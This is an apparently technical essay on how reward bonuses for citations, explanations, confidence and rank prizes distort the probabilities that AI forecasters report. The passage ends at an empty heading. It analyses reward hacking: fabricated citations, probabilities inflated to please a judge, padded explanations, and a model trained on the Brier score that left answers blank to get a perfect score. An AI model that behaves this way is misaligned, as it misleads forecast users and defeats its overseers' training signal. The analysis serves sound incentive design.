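# How rewards for citations, stated mechanisms and confidence affect honest probability reports by AI forecasters

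## What an AI forecaster reports and how it is scored

An AI forecaster is a system that uses a large language model to estimate how likely a future event is. Given a question such as "Will this bill become law before June?", it searches for information, reasons about what it finds and states a probability. Once the answer is known, a formula scores that probability against what happened. Developers use these scores to train forecasters, and tournament organisers use them to divide prize money. Both usually choose a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimate.

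Many designers also want sources, a causal explanation or a statement of confidence, and the obvious way to get them is to reward them. But a forecaster may be able to earn more of this extra reward by stating a probability other than the one it believes, inventing a source or padding the explanation. Whether it can depends on how the designer sets up the reward, and in many cases a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find out before training starts.

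In the summer of 2026, two AI systems beat all of the more than 600 human entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026). In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a difference well within what chance could produce.

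### From question to reward

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI forecasters generally work. The forecaster starts with a question and whatever information exists before a fixed decision time. It takes an action, such as searching or using a calculator, reads the result, and repeats until it issues a forecast. The simplest systems answer in one step without searching.

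*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that runs this loop every day. At 20:00 the system takes a batch of questions whose answers should be known the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will fall between 84 and 85°F. For each question, the model must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores a record of the searches, their results and the final probability. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, adds a reward to each record and uses the completed records to adjust the model's parameters. If a source has not yet published an answer, the system does not score that question.

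The reward in this system depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. Searching or reasoning increases the reward only if it leads to a better probability.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes a training run in which the forecasting company Mantic separated research from prediction. Research agents collected background for about 10,000 questions, and the model being trained received only their summaries and made the predictions. The events had already happened, but after the model's training data ended, so that data did not include the outcomes. On a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models of the time. Without the research summaries and Mantic's prediction tools, it gained 3 points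 instead of 7 and never reached 38.6, where the version with both had started. By November, Mantic was training a single agent to do both the research and the prediction.

### The Brier score and the log score

The forecaster's belief, q, is the probability it actually assigns to the event, and its report, p, is the probability it states. The report is honest when p equals q.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, so a designer who wants a reward uses the negative. A forecaster with belief q expects a loss of (1 − p)² with probability q and a loss of p² with probability 1 − q. On average that comes to

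q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term, q(1 − q), is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The term before it is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q. Honest reporting therefore gives a lower expected loss than any other report, which makes the Brier score *strictly* proper. A misreport raises the expected loss by the square of the difference between p and q.

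The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. A higher log score is better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). That slope is positive when p is below q, zero at q and negative above it, so the log score is strictly proper too. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas the log score falls without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches 0.

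An invented example will serve from here on. A forecaster has to say whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at its next meeting, and its belief is 0.60. Its answer has three parts:

- a probability, 0.60 if the forecaster is honest;
- two citations, one to the minutes of the bank's last meeting and one to the latest inflation figures;
- a mechanism field, which states in one sentence how the event would come about: "Inflation has fallen faster than the bank projected, so a majority of the committee will vote to cut."

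A pure scoring rule scores only the reported probability. The table shows the forecaster's expected score for different reports when it believes the probability is 0.60.

| Report | Brier score if the bank cuts | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.673 |
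| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.696 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.984 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | no lower limit |

A report of 0.70 scores better than the honest report if the bank cuts, which the forecaster believes has a 60% chance of happening. It still scores worse on average, because it loses more when the bank holds than it gains when the bank cuts. A proper scoring rule therefore favors honest reports only on average, and any single outcome can reward the wrong report. Mantic encountered this in its November work. In a simulation that Thinking Machines Lab published, an overconfident forecast scored higher than a perfectly calibrated one in 60% of 250 trials, but the calibrated forecast had a much better mean log score.

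Noise of this kind makes training harder and affects the choice of scoring rule. Thinking Machines Lab reports that in the March run the Brier score gave more stable training than the log score, possibly because its values stay between 0 and 1. In November Mantic kept the log score and added a second term to reduce the noise. This term is the score the report would get on average if the outcome followed a reference forecast made by an ensemble of frontier models, so it is highest when the report matches the reference. If a forecaster expects the reference to differ from its own belief, its best report now lies somewhere between the two, even though the term was added only to reduce noise.

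### Why designers want more than a number

A reader who sees only "0.60" can't check it before the meeting. The number might rest on the minutes and the inflation data, or the model might have copied the market's odds. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by people with outstanding records (superforecasters), describes a similar case. The firm's superforecasters barely changed their forecast on a Federal Reserve question because the Fed itself had given no signal, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will move when the market moves. The firm has a commercial interest in this claim, which is too sweeping for systems that read primary sources. But a reader with two citations to open can at least find out whether a forecast rests on such sources or on the market's odds.

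Readers who use a forecast, such as bond traders, also want to know which news should change the probability, and the number alone doesn't show this. Some publishers already include the reasoning. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents AI probabilities with rationales from the three forecasting companies that supplied them, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and lets readers search the questions and rationales together.

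The outcome does not show whether the forecaster's reasoning was good. Suppose the bank cuts rates because a large lender collapses, while inflation stays where it was. The report of 0.60 still gets a Brier score of 0.16, the same as if the stated mechanism had been right. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the related point that prediction markets cannot pay out on causal questions, such as whether one party's victory would itself harm the economy, because they need an observable event to settle the bet. A designer who wants to reward a good mechanism therefore needs a person or another language model to grade it.

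Outcomes also arrive late. The rate decision may be six weeks away, and many worthwhile questions take years to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a new system waits 50 days before it appears on the main leaderboard, even though the benchmark was built for speed. Han and colleagues shorten the wait by choosing questions that resolve the next day, and Mantic avoids it by using events that have already happened. The company UniPat AI instead rewarded the forecasting process, using a rubric (a checklist for grading the work). Han and colleagues object that this leaves a gap between what the training rewards and what a forecaster is for. They are right, but a designer whose questions resolve in 2035 may have no better training signal.

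The Brier score also rewards research, but in this example the reward is small compared with the effect of luck. Before any further reading, the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24. Suppose that an hour with the committee members' speeches would move its belief to 0.50 or 0.70, with equal chance. It would then expect a score of 0.25 or 0.21, which averages 0.23, so the research improves the expected score by 0.01. In general, the gain equals the average squared change in belief, here 0.10 squared. If a tournament pays $10 for each one-point improvement in Brier score, the hour of research is worth ten cents. The score for an honest report of 0.60 varies by 0.20 depending on the outcome, from 0.16 to 0.36. Raising the payment per point increases the reward for research and the effect of luck in the same proportion.

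Ten cents may not cover the cost of the searches, but research does seem to improve accuracy. In addition to the Mantic result above, Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that winning bots in its tournaments drew on about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, against 1.0 for the rest. This is a correlation, and careful bot makers may do many other things well, but it is consistent with research helping. Some proper scoring rules reward precise forecasts more than others do, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) has a chapter on the subject. Most designers start with something simpler, such as a bonus for each citation.

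### What can go wrong

A bonus of 0.01 for a third citation would raise the forecaster's reward exactly as much as the hour of research, and a third citation takes seconds to produce. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward while doing worse at what that reward was meant to measure, usually starts this way. The model doesn't need to intend it, because training methods such as GRPO sample several answers and reinforce those that score above the group's average, whether the higher score comes from good work or an easy trick.

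With forecasts the damage can take three forms, and it pays to keep them apart because each leaves different traces.

The first is fabricated support. To collect the bonus, the forecaster cites a speech that no committee member gave, or a real speech that has nothing to do with interest rates. It can still report 0.60, so its Brier score does not change. No amount of outcome data will reveal the problem, so someone has to open the source and read it.

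A distorted probability is nearly the reverse case. Both citations may be real and the mechanism sensible, but the forecaster states 0.70 while believing 0.60 because the judge who grades the explanation likes a firm conclusion. According to the table, this distortion of 0.10 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, which a modest bonus could easily outweigh. The harm does show up in outcomes, though slowly. Across many such questions, events the forecaster put at 70% would happen about 60% of the time. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

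Over-elaboration can occur even when the sources and the probability are sound. The one-sentence mechanism grows into five paragraphs that cover oil prices, a bond auction and the coming election, because longer explanations earned higher grades. Readers lose time and have trouble finding the two facts on which the forecast rests. The longer account may also be less likely to be true. If it needs five steps to happen in turn, and each has a 0.90 chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.59. The added text also may not show how the model arrived at its number. Xu and colleagues caution that a coherent record of reasoning need not be faithful, since agents can reach conclusions that their earlier steps do not support. They say this is especially hard to notice in forecasting, where nobody knows the right answer when the forecast is made.

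## Check whether the extra reward changes the best probability to report

A designer who plans to reward citations or explanations can work out on paper whether the reward will change the reported probability. Let V(p) be the largest extra reward, net of effort, that the forecaster can get if it reports p. The definition uses the largest reward because the forecaster also chooses its sources and wording. If it reports 0.70, it will pick the citations and mechanism that earn the most alongside that report, and V(0.70) is what they earn after any deduction for producing them, such as a penalty for searches or length.

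Under the Brier score, a forecaster with belief q that reports p then expects a total reward of

V(p) − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Honesty is the best policy as long as no other report gains more in V than it loses in (p − q)².

### When honesty survives

Suppose first that the extra reward does not depend on the outcome and that V is smooth. The slope of the expected total in p is V′(p) − 2(p − q), which must be zero at any best report strictly between 0 and 1. If the honest report, p = q, is best, then V′(q) = 0. For honesty to be best at every belief, V′ must be zero everywhere, so V must be constant. Conversely, a constant V adds the same amount to every report, so it does not change which report is best.

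Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove this for strictly proper scores in general, given enough smoothness. If G(q) is the score an honest forecaster with belief q expects, the slope of the total is G″(p)(q − p) + V′(p), and at p = q only V′(q) remains, as before. G″ measures how steeply the score penalizes a misreport. It is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. The proposition allows only a constant bonus, so a sloping straight-line bonus is not safe either, even though the paper's abstract singles out "non-affine" bonuses, those whose graph is not a straight line.

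An extra reward V that has jumps or kinks also makes honesty suboptimal at some beliefs. Honesty at belief q requires V(p) − V(q) ≤ (p − q)², and honesty at belief p requires V(q) − V(p) ≤ (p − q)², so V(p) and V(q) can differ by at most (p − q)². If we divide the distance between p and q into n equal steps, V can change by at most (p − q)²/n² in each step, and therefore by at most (p − q)²/n in total. This limit shrinks to zero as n grows, so V must be the same for every report.

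In practice, V depends on the question and on the evidence the forecaster has found. The test is therefore whether, for a given question and body of evidence, the extra reward changes as the report moves away from q. A bonus that peaked exactly at the forecaster's belief would do no harm, but the designer would need to know that belief already to build one.

If the extra reward depends on the outcome, V(p) alone is not enough, because a bonus given only when the bank cuts is worth more to a forecaster that expects a cut. The score and the extra reward must then add up to a proper scoring rule. Let A(p) be the total reward if the event happens and B(p) the total if it does not. Then qA(p) + (1 − q)B(p) must be highest at p = q, for every q. This test applies to a bonus for a correct answer and to any bonus the designer releases only after a good forecast.

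*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) derives the condition under which honest reporting is optimal for human experts with a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In its example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is too high. The hall's owner gives the weather forecaster a small kickback if she rents it. If the mayor pays the forecaster by an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster will exaggerate the chance of rain. If she knows the size of the kickback, she can make honesty optimal again by deducting it from the payment whenever she rents the hall.

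Some rewards that depend on the outcome leave the best probability to report unchanged. Adding a second proper score does, because the sum of two proper scores is proper. So does adding 0.05 whenever the bank cuts, whatever the forecaster reported, provided the forecaster cannot influence the bank. The base score needs the same check before anything is added to it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proved that the rule then used on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a probability much higher than the one they believed.

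### Three bonuses under the Brier score

For a smooth V, setting the slope to zero gives the best report directly:

p = q + V′(p)/2.

The distortion is half the slope of the bonus, until the report runs into 0 or 1.

Suppose a judge marks how strongly the mechanism field argues for a rate cut, and the highest mark a forecaster can get rises in proportion to the stated probability p, giving a bonus of 0.2p. The slope is 0.2, so the distortion is 0.10. A forecaster that believes the probability of a cut is 0.60 does best by reporting 0.70. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25, but its bonus rises from 0.12 to 0.14, for a net gain of 0.01. The best report is 0.10 above the forecaster's belief for beliefs up to 0.90, and 1.00 for any higher belief.

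A judge who likes firm conclusions in either direction pushes reports away from 50%. If the bonus is 0.05 × |2p − 1|, it is zero at 50% and 0.05 at either extreme. Its slope is 0.1 above one half and −0.1 below, so each report moves 0.05 further from 50%, with 0.60 becoming 0.65 and 0.30 becoming 0.25. A forecaster whose honest probability is 0.50 does equally well reporting 0.45 or 0.55, and better with either than with 0.50, so reports between 0.45 and 0.55 disappear.

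Suppose the designer instead adds a flat reward of 0.01 for any report of at least 0.80, perhaps because only forecasts that confident go out to clients. This V is flat except for a jump at 0.80. Raising a report from q to 0.80 lowers the expected accuracy score by (0.80 − q)², which is less than 0.01 when q is above 0.70. A forecaster whose belief is between 0.70 and 0.80 therefore reports exactly 0.80 (at 0.70 it is indifferent). A forecaster that believes 0.60 still reports 0.60, because moving to 0.80 would lower its expected accuracy score by 0.04, which is more than the reward.

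| Belief | Best report with bonus 0.2p | Best report with bonus 0.05 × \|2p − 1\| | Best report with 0.01 for reports of at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A model doesn't have to calculate the best report for this to happen, because training reinforces whichever samples earn more. Lovén and colleagues show that if a model's reports scatter symmetrically around its true belief (with bell-shaped noise, for instance), a Brier score plus any bonus that rises with the report pushes the average report upward from the honest starting point. Training can more easily miss a bonus that starts at a threshold. If the bonus starts at 0.80 and the samples for a belief of 0.75 never reach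 it, no sample earns the bonus and the honest report can remain.

Lovén and colleagues also tested the threshold case in an experiment with small language models and 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model answered each question up to 32 times, and they took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. They selected the answer with the best Brier score plus a bonus for confidence above a threshold. With no bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers roughly halved the average Brier score. With a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the answers selected for questions where the model's true success rate was below 0.7 had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. The pattern was the same in two other model families. The bonuses were large, with weights from a quarter to four times that of the Brier score, and the selection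 used the correct answers, so the experiment shows that the incentive has the predicted shape. They leave open whether training on forecasts produces the same cluster just above the threshold.

### How large the distortion can get

A designer who doesn't know the shape of V can still limit the damage if the bonus has a known range. Call the gap between its largest and smallest values R. A forecaster chooses p over an honest q only if the bonus makes up for the lost accuracy:

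(p − q)² ≤ V(p) − V(q) ≤ R, and so |p − q| ≤ √R.

The distortion cannot exceed the square root of the bonus's range. The threshold bonus has a range of 0.01, so its limit is 0.10, and it nearly reaches that limit when the forecaster's belief is just above 0.70. For bonuses that change more gradually, the limit is much larger than the actual distortion. For example, the bonus of 0.2p has a range of 0.2 and a limit of 0.45, but it moves reports by only 0.10. If V is smooth, half its steepest slope is also a limit, and the designer can use the smaller of the two.

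The largest possible shift in the reported probability grows with the square root of the bonus's range, so a bonus of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 can shift the report by ten percentage points. To guarantee a shift of no more than one point, the designer would have to keep the range to 0.0001, which may be too little to motivate anyone to find a source.

The same inequality also limits how much misreporting can harm accuracy. Misreporting worsens the expected Brier score by (p − q)², which is at most R, so a bonus of 0.01 can worsen it by at most 0.01 per question. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the bonus achieves. In the rate-cut example, 0.01 is everything the forecaster gained from spending an hour on the committee members' speeches. The average can also hide where the harm falls. If a client acts only on forecasts of 80% or more, it matters a great deal to them that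 some of those forecasts should have been 70%.

### The same bonus under the log score

With the log score, the condition for the best report becomes

p − q = V′(p) × p(1 − p).

With a slope of 0.2, the best report for a belief of 0.05 is about 0.06 under the log score and 0.15 under the Brier score. For a belief of 0.60, the best reports are about 0.65 and 0.70. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks near 0 and 1 because the log score penalizes a given misstatement more heavily there. Under the log score, the bonus raises the reported odds by 20–25% in both cases.

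Part of the difference arises because the two scores use different units, so a bonus of 0.2p is smaller relative to the log score's penalties than to the Brier score's. Even at 50%, where the log score's penalty for a small misreport is lowest, it is twice the Brier score's. Doubling the Brier score makes the two match at 50% and gives a fairer comparison. The bonus then raises every Brier report by 0.05, so a belief of 0.05 is reported as 0.10. That is still well above the 0.06 reported under the log score, so the log score does distort small probabilities less, though its advantage is smaller than the raw comparison suggests. This matters much more to a designer who forecasts rare disasters than to one who mostly asks about close elections.

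The threshold bonus also distorts reports less under the log score than under the Brier score. With a bonus of 0.01 for reports of at least 0.80, forecasters whose beliefs lie between about 0.74 and 0.80 do best to report 0.80 under the log score. Under the Brier score, that range starts at 0.70. The general limit on distortion also falls, from √R to √(R/2).

Mantic's reference term is a V of this kind because it varies with the reported probability but does not depend on the outcome. If it had the same weight as the log score, a forecaster that believed the probability was 0.60 and expected a reference of 0.50 would do best to report the midpoint, 0.55.

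### Bonuses that never mention the probability

The bonuses so far depend explicitly on p, and a careful designer would probably notice this. Many others depend on p only through the work needed to earn them.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.03 for two citations that support the forecast. The rule doesn't mention the reported probability, but that probability determines which citations count. A report of 0.50 or more needs sources that point to a cut, while a lower one needs sources that point to a hold. Analysts have published dozens of notes predicting a cut and hardly any predicting a hold. Say that finding two suitable sources takes effort worth 0.005 for a cut and 0.025 for a hold. Then V is 0.025 for reports of 0.50 and above, and 0.005 for lower reports.

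That is a jump of 0.02, whose square root is about 0.14, so a forecaster with any belief between about 0.36 and 0.50 now does best to report 0.50. If it believes 0.40, it gives up 0.01 in expected Brier score and saves 0.02 in effort. Our forecaster with a belief of 0.60 is already on the side that takes less effort and stays honest, so a designer who tested only that case would miss the problem. The same thing happens without an explicit effort penalty if the model fails more often to find sources for a hold, because the expected bonus is then lower on that side.

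Graded explanations work the same way, except that the bonus changes gradually instead of jumping. A judge who reads only the mechanism field may still give higher marks, on average, to the kind of text that accompanies a confident number. Lovén and colleagues show that when a reward model scores the text, the shift in the best report depends on how quickly the *average* score changes as the report rises. Under the Brier score, if the average bonus rises by 0.05 between reports of 0.50 and 0.75, the slope is 0.2 and the best report is about 0.10 too high.

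Confident reports in a log of past forecasts may have earned better grades because they came from questions with better evidence, so the log is a poor guide to what the forecaster would gain by changing its report on a given question. To estimate that slope more cleanly, the designer can fix one question and one set of search results, have a model write the best-supported answer it can at 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and send all four to the judge. If the grades differ, V is not flat. If they agree, that doesn't prove V is flat, because V is defined by the best answer available and a later model may find a better one.

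### Undoing a known distortion

If the extra reward predictably makes every report 0.10 too high, a designer can correct for this by subtracting 0.10. According to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026), a single published constant is enough to recover the true beliefs for linear bonuses under the Brier score, as long as no report has hit the end of the scale.

This reply has a theoretical basis. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that, under mild technical conditions, any scoring rule can be made proper. The forecaster states its belief, and the scoring system finds the report with the highest expected score under that belief and gives the forecaster the score for that report. The forecaster therefore has no reason to misreport its belief. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the general version, in which any decision problem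 yields a proper scoring rule once each stated belief is paired with the best action for it.

"Proper" is weaker than "strictly proper", however, and the threshold bonus shows the difference. Beliefs of 0.72 and 0.78 both lead to a best report of 0.80. If a system automatically converted each stated belief into the best report, both would earn the same reward, so a forecaster who believed 0.72 would lose nothing by stating 0.78. Without the conversion, the reader sees 0.80 in both cases and cannot tell which belief the forecaster held. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that no correction can recover beliefs pooled in this way, but add that a reader who only wants a yes or no may not mind. In our example, a report of at least 0.80 reliably identifies a belief of at least 0.70. That is enough for someone deciding whether to act at 70%, but not for someone pricing a bond, who needs the probability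 itself.

The larger difficulty is that the designer has to know V, and usually doesn't. V depends on the judge's tastes, the evidence available for each question, and the forecaster's skill at finding and presenting that evidence. Training continually changes that skill, so a constant that was right in the first week may be wrong in the fourth. Boutilier proved that when the decision maker is uncertain about the expert's stake, no payment rule can guarantee honesty in general. The distortion still has a limit, which grows with the square root of the uncertainty. If the designer knows V to within 0.005 either way, the uncertainty spans 0.01, and √0.01 is 0.10. So even a fairly precise estimate of V allows an error as large as the one the bonus of 0.2p created.

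Boutilier's deduction suggests a better use for an estimate of V than correcting reports afterwards. The designer can subtract V(p) from the bonus, so that each explanation is graded against the best one anyone could write for the same probability. Better support for a given probability still earns more. If the estimate is accurate, the best available bonus is zero at every probability, so the bonus doesn't favor reporting one probability over another. An error in the estimate leaves a small incentive to misreport, but the designer no longer deliberately creates a large one.

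### Prizes for rank

For years, forecasting contests have ranked contestants by a proper score and given a prize to whoever comes first. The prize is an extra reward that depends on the outcome, the contestant's own report and everyone else's reports.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models a forecaster who cares about both a proper score and beating a rival, and finds that she should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. The first forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports slightly more than 0.9,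 she wins if the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 0.8.

Moving her report from 0.80 to 0.91 worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.012 and raises her chance of winning by 0.6, so she gains from the move if the prize is worth more than about 0.02 on the Brier scale. Real prizes are worth far more than that relative to the score on a single question. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

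A forecaster who is far ahead in a contest has an incentive to hedge, not to exaggerate as is usually predicted. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) considers a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing and say 50%. Suppose that for each event she knows which of two results has a 90% chance. If she gives that result 0.9 every time, her Brier score beats the others' only when the likely result happens in more than 70% of the events. If she says 0.7, it needs to happen in only more than 60%. Her expected score is worse, but she is more likely to finish first. Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedging, halfway back towards the others' forecasts, beats staying close to her beliefs even when the number of events is large, contrary to the common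 wisdom that a long enough contest makes everyone honest. They do find that two contestants will be roughly honest in a setting where both think they can win and each is unsure enough about what the other will report.

So the same prize can make reports more or less extreme, depending on the contestant's standing, which makes the distortion hard to undo. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a reader who adjusts properly for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated, but the adjustment requires knowing how much each forecaster cares about winning and what each expects of the others. A company that enters a bot in a tournament partly for publicity is unlikely to publish how much it cares about winning.

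Rank prizes also discourage forecasters from explaining their reasoning, which is a problem if you want mechanisms as well as probabilities. When Sempere and Lawsen looked at the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, seven had commented on 15% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster told them they had commented less over time, especially when money was at stake, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". The low rates might have other causes, such as the tedium of writing comments, but contestants do have a reason to withhold good arguments, since sharing them helps their rivals.

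Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with a fixed, non-random rule for picking the winner cannot always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities. They instead propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning is a proper score.

The construction is based on a rule in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which pays each forecaster the difference between her own score and the average of the others' scores. Like a flat V, the subtracted average doesn't change her best report, because nothing she reports can affect it. With two forecasters, each starts with a one-half chance of winning, which rises or falls by half the difference between their Brier scores. In the case above, the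 forecaster who honestly reports 0.8 has a 0.485 chance of winning if the event happens and a 0.585 chance if it doesn't. Reporting 0.91 would lower her chance on average.

However, a single such lottery is close to a coin toss, and the better forecaster often loses. Witkowski and colleagues reduce the luck by holding one lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty. But this method guarantees honesty only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's view of the others, which is not the case in a tournament with six questions about the same central bank.

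## Add a confidence field

In the rate-cut example, a designer who adds a "confidence" field may want to know how likely the forecaster's answer is to be right, how sure the forecaster is that 0.60 is the correct probability, or whether it has enough evidence to forecast at all. Each needs a different reward, and no reward based on a single outcome can make a forecaster report honestly how sure it is of a probability.

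### The chance that an answer is right

For a yes-or-no question, the forecast already gives the chance that the answer is right. If a forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, a separate confidence in that answer would either repeat the 0.60 or contradict it. The field becomes useful when the forecaster writes its own answer, as in "Who will be the bank's next governor?" The forecaster then names one person and states how likely that name is to be right. Let c be the stated confidence and s the probability the forecaster actually gives its answer.

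Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only correct answers, so stating the confidence c honestly earns no extra reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased its overconfidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). It pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between c and that 1 or 0. The expected reward is

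s − (c − s)² − s(1 − s) = s² − (c − s)².

The first part of their theorem shows that, for any given answer, the best confidence to state is c = s, because c appears only in the squared term. The reward for correctness passes the V(p) test here because, once the forecaster has chosen its answer, changing c does not change that reward. The second part shows that, when confidence is reported honestly, the answer most likely to be right gets the highest reward, since s² rises with s.

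The Brier score alone would not achieve the second part. An honest report would then earn −s(1 − s), which is highest when s is 0 or 1. A model could therefore get a perfect score by leaving the answer blank, which guarantees it is wrong, and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its Brier score was perfect.

The proof compares the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at the same stated confidence c. When c is at its best value, a small change to it barely affects the expected reward, so the gap between the two rewards equals the slope of the best attainable reward as s rises. Better answers therefore never lower the best attainable reward, as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same c. Under RLCR the gap is 2c, which is never negative.

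The log score fails this check. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for a right answer and adds the log score. At a stated confidence of 0.10, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.10 = −1.30 and a wrong one earns ln 0.90 = −0.11.

| Chance the answer is right (s) | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier score | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.15 |
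| 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, an answer certain to be wrong, such as a blank, scores 0, and an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19. An attempt beats a blank only when its chance of being right is above about 0.65. No fixed bonus for correctness fully solves this problem, because the log score's penalty for a right answer stated at low confidence has no limit. If the designer restricts the stated confidence c to between 0.01 and 0.99, a bonus of 4.6 is enough. The Brier score needs a bonus of at least 1. With a bonus of 0.5, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.06, less than a blank. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions of this kind for any pair of rewards, one for right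 answers and one for wrong, that depend on the stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They removed none, one or both of the two passages needed for each question, so that the model would often lack the evidence, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers. The error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training with RLCR, with similar accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively). On mathematics problems, the error was 0.26 with correctness alone and 0.10 with RLCR, again at almost equal accuracy.

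The RLCR model's confidence field was informative on HotpotQA. The model used the full range of confidence, and if you picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time. For the model trained on correctness alone, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. The RLCR model's calibration error alone does not show that the field is informative, because a model that reported 0.62 every time would also have an error near zero.

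RLCR's results were weaker on six datasets the model had not trained on, where its calibration error averaged 0.21, though correctness-only training did much worse at 0.46. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the HotpotQA error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds that existing calibration methods reduce that model's accuracy. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

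RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, but most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis. Adding the analysis reduced the RLCR model's error to 0.03 and roughly doubled the length of its output.

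The flaw in the log score doesn't always show up in training either. Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game and told the model in the prompt that it could enter an invalid answer with confidence 0. Under the log score, the model soon did this almost every time. On HotpotQA, where the prompt offered no such option, the model trained with the log score kept answering and reached 59.5% accuracy. One possible reason is that GRPO can reinforce only what the model already samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this limit for stated confidence. A designer who relies on it is assuming that the model will never sample an invalid answer with confidence 0.

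### When a good guess earns too little

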